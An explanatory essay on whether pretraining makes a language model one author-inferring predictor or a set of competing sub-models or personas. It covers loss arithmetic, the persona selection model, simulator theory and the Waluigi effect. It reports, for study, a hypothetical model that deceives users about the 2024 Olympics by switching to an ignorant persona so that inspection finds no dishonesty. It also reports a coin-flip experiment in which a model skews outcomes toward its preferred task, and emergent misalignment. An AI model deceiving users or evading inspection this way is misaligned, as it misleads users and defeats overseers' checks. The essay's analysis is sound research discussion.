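# Does Cross-Entropy Pretraining Make a Language Model a Set of Competing Sub-Models or Personas?

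## What the question asks

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers first train it to predict enormous quantities of existing text, mostly from the web, using a penalty called cross-entropy loss to correct its errors. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which can continue almost any document, such as a court judgment, a recipe, a forum argument or computer code. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant.

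The people who wrote the training text disagreed with one another, joked, lied and made mistakes, and a base model can continue any of their writing. Some researchers describe the model as a single predictor that can write in many voices, as a novelist can. Others hold that the network contains several smaller models, one for each behaviour, which compete for control of the output. The cross-entropy loss may help explain the model's range, because it heavily penalises a model for ruling out text that then occurs. But the loss applies only to predictions, so each step from it to a claim about parts inside the network needs its own evidence.

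### Training on a single token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, follow one example through the whole procedure. The text so far is "So long and thanks for". The network computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

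p(w) = exp(u_w) / Σ_v exp(u_v)

Here u_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary, in which logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Suppose the next word in the training text is "all", to which the model gave a probability of 0.44. The loss on this token is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats. It does not depend on how the model divided the remaining probability among the other three words. The training procedure then moves one place along, supplying the true word even if the model favoured another, and computes the next loss. It averages the losses over a batch of text and adjusts all the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average. The loss on each token pushes the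 logit of the correct token up by one minus its probability and the logit of every other token down by that token's probability. In the example, "all" is pushed up by 0.56, and the other words are pushed down by 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Because the model uses the same weights for every sentence, a correction made on this one also changes predictions elsewhere.

When a token occurs, the model's loss is 0.69 nats if it gave that token a probability of 0.5, 4.6 if it gave it 0.01, and 9.2 if it gave it 0.0001. Each further division of the probability by a hundred adds another 4.6 nats, without limit. Raising the probability of an already likely token lowers the loss only slightly. For example, suppose the text in some context continues one way 99 times in 100 and another way once. A model that gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 0.056 nats. A model that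 gives them 0.9999 and 0.0001 has a loss about 0.01 nats lower on each common case but 4.6 nats higher on each rare one, so its average loss is 0.092. This tendency to favour models that cover whatever occurs is called mass-covering, and it has conditions and limits.

The next token in real text is often uncertain. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in passages of web text, and they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, a large model of that period, ranked the right token first 56% of the time on the same data. Bigger models do better (in a second comparison, the rate rose from 48% to 58% as the models grew from 125 million to 6 billion parameters), but some of the uncertainty comes from the text itself, since no reader of "thanks for" can know for certain what comes next. For this reason,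 models are trained to produce a full probability distribution over possible next tokens rather than a single best guess.

Post-training further changes the base model's weights. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses, again with cross-entropy loss, and then use reinforcement learning or related methods to make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. In conversation, the resulting model answers by default as one character, the Assistant.

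### What happens inside the network

Current language models are mostly transformers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, describe how a transformer turns text into logits. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original 2017 transformer). The vector passes through a stack of layers, 12 in a small model and 96 or more in a large one. Every layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward component, which processes each position's vector separately. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", attention lets the vector for "it" pick up information from "chicken".

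Both components take the vector as input and add their output to it. The running total is called the residual stream. The textbook credits this view of the transformer to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix with one column per token in the vocabulary to get the logits. Because every layer adds to the same stream, a diagram of the architecture cannot show whether some weights belong to one behaviour and others to another. Researchers have to test this by experiment, for instance by deleting weights or by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the stream and observing how the behaviour changes.

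To generate text, a program samples a token, drawing it at random according to the model's probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the network again. With the probabilities above, it would draw "all" 44 times in 100. Programs often divide the logits by a number below one, called the temperature, to make the most likely tokens even more likely. A temperature of 0.5 raises the share of "all" to 59 in 100. Each sampled token becomes part of the context for the next, so two runs with the same weights and opening can produce a joke and a farewell letter. Variety across samples is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model contains several sub-models.

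### Personas and sub-models

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use "persona" for the characters that a language model learns to simulate during pretraining. One example is a short story completed by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. They argue that predicting such a story well requires some model of what Linda and David each believe and want, and of the implied author. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, use a narrower unit, a speaker in a particular state, with its emotions, beliefs and goals, so one person in two moods could count twice.

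People disagree about how far the term "persona" extends beyond individual humans. In the broadest usage, a persona is any process that produces a recognisable kind of text, because recognising the kind helps to predict the next token. This includes the group of editors behind an encyclopedia article, sometimes hundreds of them, and the program that writes a log file. The objection is that "persona" suggests goals, beliefs and character, which an automatic weather station lacks. A compromise includes an article's editors as a group, or another AI system acting towards a goal, but excludes the weather station. Marks and colleagues also count some nonhuman characters, including chatbots and computer-controlled video game characters.

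This is partly a dispute about the word *persona*, but the definition affects what the evidence can show. A model can tell log files from novels without having learned anything about character. It is clearer to call anything that produces a recognisable kind of text a *source*, and to use *persona* only for characters and kinds of author.

A *sub-model* is a part of the network that could produce one behaviour by itself and that researchers could remove without destroying the other behaviours. A model can have personas without having sub-models, just as a novelist can write many characters with one brain. Marks and colleagues at one point imagine "persona submodules" inside a base model, but they offer the idea as an aid to thinking, not as a finding.

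A more direct claim shows why both halves of the definition matter. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) run text typical of a persona through a model, score each weight by its size and by how active its input is on that text, and switch off the low-scoring weights. They describe what remains as a subnetwork for that persona. Yet the weights kept for opposed Myers-Briggs personality types, such as introvert and extravert, differ on average by only 0.75% to 1.34%. Each subnetwork may well produce its behaviour alone, but removing one whole would also remove most of the other.

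Sub-models would compete if distinct parts of the model pushed towards different continuations of the same input and the output depended on which push was stronger. This differs from competition between tokens, which happens in every language model because softmax makes probabilities add up to one, so a higher probability for "all" leaves less for "the" and "your".

### Three claims and one prompt

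People who describe a language model as "many models in one" often conflate three claims. The first, *spread*, is that the model's output distribution keeps probability on many continuations. The second, *source-tracking*, is that the network represents which of many possible sources is writing. The third and strongest, *separate parts*, is that the network consists of separable sub-models that compete. The textbook prompt "So long and thanks for" is enough to distinguish them.

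A model can spread probability over several next words without tracking the source of the text. The n-gram model, the oldest kind of language model, is essentially a table of counts. Suppose the table shows that, of 100 appearances of "and thanks for" in its training text, 44 were followed by "all", 33 by "the", 15 by "your" and 8 by "that". It then gives the same probabilities as the neural network in the example and has the same loss on this token, although nothing in the table represents a writer. If the sentence "I have loved my nine years in this office." is added before the prompt, a model that tracks the source could adjust its probabilities, but the table uses only the last three words, so its probability for "all" stays at 0.44.

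In a simplified example with invented figures, a network does track the source, and the writer is either an enthusiast quoting the title of Douglas Adams's novel *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish* or a colleague leaving a job. Without the added sentence, the network gives the enthusiast a weight of 0.4 and the colleague 0.6. With it, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95. The probability of each word is the weighted average of the two writers' probabilities.

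| Next word | Enthusiast | Colleague | Prompt alone | With the office sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| the | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| your | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| that | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Given only the prompt, this network makes the same predictions as the table of counts. Adding the extra sentence shifts only the network's predictions. This suggests that the network tracks the source of the text but doesn't prove it, because a huge table of counts for longer stretches of text would show the same shift. To establish source-tracking, researchers have to find information about the writer in the network's internal activity.

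Source-tracking does not require a separate part for each source. The network could hold the weight on the enthusiast as a single quantity in the residual stream, and the same later layers could use it to compute the logits for both writers. Deleting one of those layers would then worsen the predictions for both. A different network might have one block of parameters that produces the enthusiast's column, another that produces the colleague's, and a mechanism that blends the two. Deleting the first block would leave the predictions for the colleague intact. Both networks could produce the same numbers in every row of the table, and so have the same loss.

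The published arguments mostly stop short of separate parts. Kang and colleagues write the distribution of human utterances as a mixture over unobserved author states:

p\*(u | c) = ∫ p\*(u | c, z) p\*(z | c) dz

Here u is the next utterance, c the conversation so far and z the speaker's state. The formula describes how people produce text, so it would hold even if the model trained on that text were a table of counts. Kang and colleagues rely on *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) for the further claim that a trained model has internal representations corresponding to z. Andreas argues that a model predicting the next word can infer and represent properties of the agent likely to have written the text. This is source-tracking, and it does not establish how the model is organised internally.

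### Why the answer matters

The answer affects where developers would look for unwanted behaviour and how they would remove it. Suppose they train a model to stop insulting its users. If a separate part of the model produced the insults, training might only have reduced that part's influence on the output, and an unusual prompt or later training could revive it. Engineers might also be able to find the part and remove it. If a single predictor produces all the output, there may be no such part to remove, because the ability to write an insulting character is tied to the ability to write fiction. Training would then have changed how probable an insulting speaker is in a given conversation, and a context that made one probable again could bring the insults back.

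The other practical question is whether a model can be understood as a single agent. Marks and colleagues ask whether the Assistant is the "locus of agency", the place where any pursuit of goals originates. If it is, making the system safe means making sure this one character has safe intentions. They also describe how that could fail. In their example, a base model has two personas: Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to present an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user is deceived, but examining either character for dishonesty would find none, because Bob is honest and Alice never answers the question.

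## The view that the network contains competing sub-models

The argument that a language model consists of separable, competing parts has three steps. First, the loss is higher if the network cannot imitate a common kind of author, so the network has to keep whatever it needs to imitate each one. Second, different documents push the weights in different directions, so training may build partly separate machinery for different authors. Third, all of this machinery contributes to the same logits, so parts that raise the logits of different words compete. No single work appears to make the whole argument. Researchers have defended the steps separately, usually for other purposes, and the second is the weakest.

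### From many authors to many skills

In the example of the enthusiast and the departing colleague, if a network predicted every text as if the colleague had written it, its average loss on the word after "So long and thanks for" would be about 1.6 nats. A network that used the weighted average of the two writers' probabilities would have a loss of about 1.2, the lowest any single distribution could achieve. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) gives the general result that the average of several distributions minimises the mean forward KL divergence. In this example, that divergence is the extra loss from predicting each writer with one shared distribution instead of the writer's own.

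Imitating an author can require a model of what people believe and want, as Marks and colleagues argue with the story of Linda and David. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about knowledge in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. Predicting a conversation between two physicists requires knowing a good deal of physics, and continuing "2534 + 7261 =" requires arithmetic, since memorising every sum would be very inefficient. These arguments concern the abilities a network needs, and the abilities needed to imitate two different authors could still depend on the same weights.

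Michaud and colleagues also come closest to a theory of how separate parts might form. They conjecture that networks learn in discrete units, or "quanta", each an "indivisible computational module" that retrieves a fact or carries out an algorithm. In their account, a network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and training adds the most frequently useful ones first. They tested this on small networks trained on 500 versions of a puzzle, some much more common than others. In each version, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 added up to an odd or an even number, and part of the input indicated which version applied. The overall loss fell smoothly during training, but the loss on each version stayed flat for a while and then dropped, generally earlier for the more common versions.

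The experiment shows only that the networks learned the versions at different times. They could have stored them all in overlapping weights, so even if authors' habits resembled these puzzles, each kind of document would not necessarily add a module. Ordinary text also divides less cleanly into separate tasks. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across a family of language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On most tokens the loss improved at several model sizes, which suggests to them that most predictions draw on several quanta.

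They also grouped tokens by their gradients, the directions in which each token's loss would move the weights, and found clusters that corresponded to coherent behaviours. This is some evidence that different text trains different things. But the clusters are skills, and many characters can use the same skill. An honest accountant and a fraudster both need arithmetic, for example. Skills can also depend on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites later work in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. Removing a shared prerequisite would damage every skill built on it, the opposite of what one would expect if the skills were separate parts.

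The theory also qualifies the claim that the network keeps every author. If each quantum takes up roughly the same number of parameters, a network of a given size has room for only a limited number of quanta, and it doesn't learn the least used ones, even though each omission raises the loss.

### Lottery tickets

The idea that a large network contains smaller, self-sufficient ones owes much to *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018). Frankle and Carbin hypothesized that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from the same starting weights, would match the full network's accuracy in at most as many training steps. To find such a "winning ticket", they trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. In small image-recognition networks, the winning tickets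 had 10–20% of the original weights or fewer. When they kept the same connections but drew new random starting values, the subnetworks performed far worse, so the starting values mattered as well as the connections.

Frankle and Carbin suggest that a network begins with a vast number of candidate solutions and that training selects among them, but they call this an "untested conjecture". Applying it to personas goes a step further, because their experiments could not show two winning tickets for different behaviours in the same network. Each network learned one task, and each winning ticket performed the whole task.

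Ye and colleagues propose that several winning tickets, one per persona, coexist in a single language model. However, they switch off weights in a trained model and do not reset and retrain the rest, so their subnetworks are not winning tickets in the original sense.

### Many paths to one output

Another source of the idea is *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016), a study of image-recognition networks. In these networks, as in a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. A signal can pass through each layer or skip it, so a network with three layers has eight possible paths from input to output, and each extra layer doubles the number. Veit and colleagues asked whether these paths behave like an ensemble, a group of separate models whose predictions are combined.

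"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" tests its claim by deleting layers from trained networks. In an older type of network without skip connections, deleting any one layer reduced performance to chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks of layers, deleting a single block usually made no noticeable difference. The error rose smoothly as more blocks were deleted at random, and was still only about 20% after ten deletions.

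These results show that a network can add up many contributions and survive the loss of some, but not that each contribution has its own behaviour. If each did, deleting one block should have ruined one ability and spared the rest. Most deletions did little harm to any ability, which looks more like redundancy than specialisation. The paths also overlap heavily, since every block lies on half of them, and Veit and colleagues say that residual networks are "not strict ensembles".

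But the addition does support the last step of the argument. Multiplying a sum of vectors by the output matrix is the same as multiplying each vector separately and adding the results. Apart from a rescaling before this multiplication, each layer of a transformer therefore adds its own amount to every word's logit. If one part of the network raises the logit of "Yes" and another lowers it, the output depends on the total.

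Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, build a mathematical theory on this kind of addition and come closest to stating the whole chain of reasoning. They treat each author or style in the training text as an agent with its own probability distribution over the next word, and the network as a combination of "subagents", each also a distribution. Because cross-entropy training rewards log-probability, they measure how well an outcome suits a subagent by the log of the probability that the subagent assigns to it. But they assume the subagents exist and do not derive them from training. They also state that the components need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a real model.

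### Two meanings of "compete"

Suppose two equally weighted parts predict whether the next word is "Yes" or "No". Part A gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9, and part B gives it 0.001. One way to combine them is to average the probabilities, which produces a mixture:

P(Yes) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.001 ≈ 0.45

The other way is to average the logits, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and then rescaling so that they add up to one. With weights of one half, the powers are square roots:

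P(Yes) = √(0.9 × 0.001) / [√(0.9 × 0.001) + √(0.1 × 0.999)] ≈ 0.09

*Softplus Regressions and Convex Polytopes* (2016) calls these rules the linear and the logarithmic opinion pool. If each part has a weight of one instead of one half, the logarithmic pool becomes a product of experts. This is equivalent to adding the two parts' logits instead of averaging them, and it lowers the probability of "Yes" further, to about 0.009.

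Drawing a word from the mixture is equivalent to choosing one part at random and drawing the word from that part. Half the time that part is A, so the probability of "Yes" cannot drop below 0.45, however low its probability under B. Multiplication provides no such minimum. If B's probability for "Yes" fell from 0.001 to 0.0001, the average would still be 0.45, but the square-root formula's result would fall from 0.09 to 0.03. *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion* (2014) describes this as "veto" power and warns that one overconfident expert can spoil the combined prediction.

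Informal discussions of the idea use both meanings. The online essay *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* refers to a popular image of a language model as an alien monster behind a friendly mask, and proposes that the model is only "a giant pile of masks". In its example, a scientist would answer a question with A or B, a doctor with A or C, and a poet with A or D. The essay averages their answers, which gives A half the probability if each person is equally likely to give either answer. Multiplying the probabilities would leave only A, the one answer all three might give. A reader's reply describes something closer to a veto, in which modules for "serious" and "flippant" inhibit each other, so the output is not half serious and half flippant.

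Parts whose probabilities are multiplied together can also reinforce one another. Lee and colleagues count a part as better off in the combination if, on average, the outcomes suit it better than those it would produce alone. They prove that with only two possible outcomes, no combination can make one part better off without making another worse off. With three or more outcomes, all the parts can be better off. For example, suppose A and B both give "Yes" a probability of 0.7. A gives almost all of the rest to "Maybe" and only 0.0001 to "No", and B does the reverse. "Maybe" and "No" both become unlikely in the combination because one part gives each of them almost no probability. The probability of "Yes" therefore rises to 0.98, and both parts are better off.

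The loss favours averaging the authors' predictions, but adding logits multiplies them. If A and B each imitated one of two authors who wrote equal shares of the text, "Yes" would occur 45% of the time. A network that averaged the two parts would have a loss of 0.69 nats, while one that simply added their logits would have a loss of 2.13. To avoid the higher loss, either the parts would have to stop being faithful copies of single authors, or something else in the network would have to adjust their strength according to who seems to be writing.

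Marks and colleagues sketch a mechanism of this general kind, a "router" that selects which persona to enact, although they imagine it developing in post-training. They also describe a different picture, in which the base model resembles an operating system and "persona submodules" contain the logic for simulating characters. These submodules supply all goal-directed behaviour, and the rest of the system has no goals of its own. In this picture, the submodules don't have to compete for the output.

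A model's output alone also doesn't determine which parts produced it. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of different parts. For example, an even split between "Yes" and "No" could come from two equally weighted parts that give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, or of 0.999 and 0.001. That a model's predictions can be decomposed this way is therefore no evidence that the network contains those parts.

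### What the view predicts

If sub-models exist, researchers should be able to remove one without damaging the others. Deleting the enthusiast's part should worsen the predictions for Douglas Adams fans but not for departing colleagues, and deleting the colleague's part should worsen only the predictions for departing colleagues. Researchers would need to show both results, because one alone could simply mean that one kind of writing is harder to predict.

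The view also implies that a suppressed behaviour stays intact. If post-training has only reduced the influence of a sub-model that produces insults, any insults that a prompt brings back should be as fluent and well aimed as they were before post-training.

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. This is the reported tendency for training a model towards a good character to make the opposite character easier to elicit. They prove that if the weight of a benevolent part rises while the overall output stays close to what it was, either an opposed part must gain weight or other benevolent parts must lose it. The result depends heavily on the output barely changing. If training can make the output more benevolent, the other parts don't have to compensate.

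Finally, a small change should sometimes switch behaviour abruptly. Suppose one part favours "Yes" over "No" by 20 logits and another favours "No" by the same amount. With equal weights they cancel out, giving each word a probability of 0.5. If the first part's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and the second's falls to 0.45, the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.88. If the network averaged probabilities instead, the same change would raise it only to 0.55.

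A single predictor could produce sudden switches and revived behaviours by changing its estimate of who is writing, so these are weaker evidence for competing sub-models than selective damage is.

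## The view that one predictor infers who is writing

A network could also track the source of a text without having separate parts. A single predictor would use the text so far to estimate who or what is writing, and predict the next word accordingly.

One reason to expect a single predictor is that it would need far less capacity than a set of complete imitators, one for each author. Authors who disagree about nearly everything still share a language, most of their factual knowledge and the ability to count, so a network could learn these once and store only how authors differ. Language models can also write about combinations that their training text never contained. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a 2023 online essay by Cleo Nardo, gives the example of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen playing against Queen Elizabeth II. Presumably no record of such a game exists, so training cannot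 have built a part specifically for it, but a model can combine what it learned about chess, Carlsen and the Queen. Neither argument excludes some specialisation, since a network might use one grammar for all authors and still keep a few weights that matter only for chess notation.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas claims that a language model sometimes forms a rough representation of the likely author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that this representation affects what the model writes, much as a person's intentions affect what they say. He illustrates why prediction would call for this with the phrase "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people think rutabagas are sentient, but to continue the sentence plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone who thinks so would believe.

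Andreas demonstrates both claims with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, A, and another third believe a different set, B. The remaining third, the O-type authors, believe everything in both sets, including propositions that contradict each other. Each article has a single author and lists ten propositions that author believes. Andreas trained a small LSTM, an older design than the transformer, on 10,000 such articles without author labels. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and carries forward a vector of numbers, which had 512 entries in this network.

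When Andreas sampled new articles from the network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author. The network had learned that individual articles mostly don't contradict themselves, even though the encyclopedia as a whole does. A linear formula applied to the vector after five tokens identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. He then set the starting vector to its average value in A-type articles, and the network produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text the rest of the time.

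In that last step he changed the network's state but not its weights, so the same weights could produce text like that of different authors. A single predictor with an adjustable estimate would behave this way, although the vector might also have switched different groups of weights on and off. Real models are also less consistent. Andreas quotes a GPT-3 passage that no coherent author would have written, in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, yet her mother always made it for her when she was a child.

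### Averaging over possible authors

In the mixture formula that Kang and colleagues use, the integral becomes a sum if there are only a few possible authors:

P(next word | text) = Σ_a P(a | text) × P(next word | text, a)

The prediction is again a weighted average, in which author *a* has weight P(a | text). Suppose the text is "The moon landing was" and its author could be an encyclopedist, a member of a conspiracy forum or a satirist. The calculation below uses invented figures for the next word "faked".

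| Author | Weight before | Probability of "faked" | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedist | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| Conspiracy forum | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Satirist | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The products add up to 0.157, which is the predicted probability of "faked". If the word appears, Bayes' rule sets each author's new weight to that author's product divided by 0.157. The encyclopedist, who had been the most likely author by a wide margin, is then the least likely.

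The new weights improve later predictions. Suppose the next sentence offers evidence that the landing was faked, and that the encyclopedist would write it with probability 0.02, the forum member with probability 0.7 and the satirist with probability 0.2. A model that kept the old weights would give the sentence a probability of 0.17, while one that updated them would give it 0.57. Updating therefore lowers the loss on that sentence from 1.75 nats to 0.55.

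Reaching the lowest possible loss requires this updating. If each document has one author, the probability of a whole document is a weighted average of each author's probability of writing it. Dividing the probability of the text up to and including a word by the probability of the text before that word gives the formula above, with the updated weights. A network that reached the lowest possible loss would therefore predict exactly as if it were using Bayes' rule to infer the author, without having been programmed to. This describes only the network's output, whereas Andreas also claims that the network represents the author internally.

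The list of authors is also partly a matter of choice. Merging the forum member and the satirist into a single "unreliable writer", with a weight of 0.3 and a probability of 0.5 for "faked", would still give a prediction of 0.157. Critics object that if the same predictions can be divided into characters in many ways, a claim about which characters a model contains is arbitrary unless something besides the predictions settles it.

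Kang and colleagues use the name Persona Mixture Models for models that fit the formula well, and they use measurements on five collections of conversations to argue that base models come close to fitting it. The argument assumes that the training text is representative and that training is complete. When a model simulates a person, a prompt that gives the person's age, job and home town still fits many people, so two runs may produce speakers with incompatible life stories. Kang and colleagues don't count this as an error, because each run represents a different group of people who fit the description. They recommend including a long life story as context to hold the model to roughly one person.

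### Simulators and simulacra

A program could generate text from such a mixture by choosing an author at the start and keeping to that choice, or by drawing each word from the weighted average of the authors' predictions and then updating the weight on each author. A given text has the same probability under both procedures. Language models use the second, so a model can produce a text with a consistent author without having chosen one at the start.

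*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) builds its account of chatbots on this point. The paper compares a chatbot to an actor who improvises instead of studying a character in advance, because the model starts with many possible characters and narrows them down as the conversation proceeds. It calls this range of possible characters a "superposition of simulacra", where a simulacrum is a character the model simulates. The term superposition comes from quantum physics, but here it means only a probability distribution, like the column of weights in the table. The paper's main illustration is the game of twenty questions, in which a model can answer consistently without having chosen an object.

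The vocabulary for this view comes from a 2022 essay by a writer known as Janus, which separates the simulator from the simulacra. The simulator is the learned rule for continuing text, and the simulacra are whatever the rule produces. People who use these terms often compare the simulator to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a rock and a chess player, and the player's wish to win is not a property of the laws. Similarly, one model can write as a pacifist or a warmonger without having the goals of either, and a model that predicts text very well can simulate someone who plays chess very badly. When a model gets a question wrong, it may have been simulating someone who would get it wrong, and a different prompt might produce someone who knows the answer.

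There is reason to doubt that pretraining gives the simulator its own goal of predicting text well. An agent with that goal might try to make later text easier to predict. But pretraining never rewards influencing later text, because the training procedure always supplies the true words, whatever the network predicts. Reinforcement learning on the model's own output works differently.

Shanahan and colleagues likewise hold that the simulator has no agency, beliefs or preferences. They write that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM", and that a user who tricks a chatbot into making threats has found a nasty character that the training text made possible. But they explicitly decline to claim that a network represents simulacra internally. They aim to describe behaviour without treating the model as a person. Andreas goes further and says that researchers can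 find the author in the network's state and change it. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) still treats a chatbot as a distribution over characters, even when its default is a helpful assistant, and asks whether "I" could coherently refer to anything so unusual.

### The persona selection model

Shanahan and colleagues focus mainly on base models. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, apply similar ideas to finished assistants in their persona selection model. They propose that a network learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training refines its model of one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the product behaves. They don't claim these ideas are original, and cite Andreas, Janus and Shanahan among their predecessors.

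If this view is right, training a network to give a certain reply to a certain request should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would reply that way. Plain statements about a character should also be able to change the network's behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a network on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the network answered in German, although it had seen no demonstrations of this.

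Marks and colleagues argue that post-training reuses a persona because this is easier than building something new. Pretraining has already taught the network to simulate people who pursue goals in many circumstances, and developers train assistants to converse as a helpful and knowledgeable person would. They compare this with evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into different limbs instead of producing new bones each time. However, they acknowledge that reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go without human examples. They are unsure how completely personas explain current assistants, or whether personas will explain future ones as well.

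Kang and colleagues describe post-training differently. In their formula, the speaker's personality hardly depends on the conversation after post-training, because the model has a single voice. They think post-trained models no longer have a simple description as mixtures of human speakers.

### Fine-tuning as conditioning

Fine-tuning means further training of an existing network, and post-training is one form of it. Marks and colleagues discuss a stronger claim, which they call the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view. Conditioning is the updating that turned the weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.04, 0.76 and 0.19. On this view, fine-tuning does roughly the same thing with training examples as evidence:

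new weight of a ∝ old weight of a × P(training replies | a)

One example is a network that, after training to use archaic names for birds, also generated the statement that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Suppose the network initially gives a nineteenth-century author a weight of 0.001 and a modern author 0.999, and that the first uses an archaic name with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.001. After one archaic name, the nineteenth-century author's weight is 0.47, and after two it is 0.999. The calculation treats the two names as independent evidence. Real fine-tuning doesn't follow it exactly, because the effect also depends on how large an adjustment the developers make for each example.

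The same reasoning appears in explanations of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model harmful more generally. One critic objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well, since most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. One reply is that if malicious programmers write such code more often than other people do, conditioning on it should make the model give them more weight as possible authors, even if that weight stays small. Even so, predictions made before an experiment would be more convincing than explanations given afterwards. The bird-name result is harder to dismiss in this way, because few modern writers use archaic names.

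Marks and colleagues conclude that the conditioning view seems "somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence". They report an experiment in which a coin flip decides which of two tasks a user gives Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heads means calculating the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the user gives the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, and it favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task across many variants. Its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

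A pure predictor with a revised picture of the Assistant should still expect a user's coin to be fair. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, or that the model has learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. Either change would go beyond selecting who speaks in the Assistant's turn. They also cite studies that found internal features specific to post-trained models, although in one study these made up less than 1% of all features.

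### The Waluigi argument

A model that keeps some weight on every character consistent with the text may give some of it to characters who are pretending. Nardo uses this to explain the Waluigi effect. In the essay's example, a prompt introduces Bob, who agrees with Alice that croissants are terrible and that a patriot eats bacon and eggs. A reader who found this on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob secretly loves croissants but lives under a tyranny that dictates what people eat for breakfast. The model therefore gives some weight to a sincere Bob, the "luigi", and some to a Bob who is secretly a rebel, the "waluigi".

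Nardo gives several reasons why the waluigi should have appreciable weight. Rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them, and stories tend to pair heroes with villains. A detailed description of a character also provides most of the information needed to describe its opposite, since only the traits have to be reversed.

Suppose the rebel starts with a weight of 0.1 and praises croissants in one reply out of 20, while the sincere Bob never does. A loyal reply lowers the rebel's weight only slightly, from 0.1 to 0.095, because the rebel usually gives loyal replies too. One reply praising croissants raises it to 1, and nothing Bob says afterwards can lower it. Because of this asymmetry, Nardo conjectures that waluigis are "attractor states" and that a long enough conversation will end in one.

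The asymmetry is real, but this conclusion does not follow from Bayesian updating. The chance that the next reply praises croissants is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. The rebel's average weight after that reply is 0.995 × 0.0955 + 0.005 × 1, which is 0.1, the same as before. Rare large increases exactly balance frequent small decreases, whatever numbers one chooses. The chance that Bob ever rebels is at most 10%, however long the conversation lasts. A run of 100 loyal replies is certain for the sincere Bob but has a probability of only 0.006 for the rebel. Nardo's claim that no behaviour is likely for the luigi but very unlikely for the waluigi may therefore be true of any single reply, but it is false of long runs. A rebel who always replied loyally would keep his weight but never take over.

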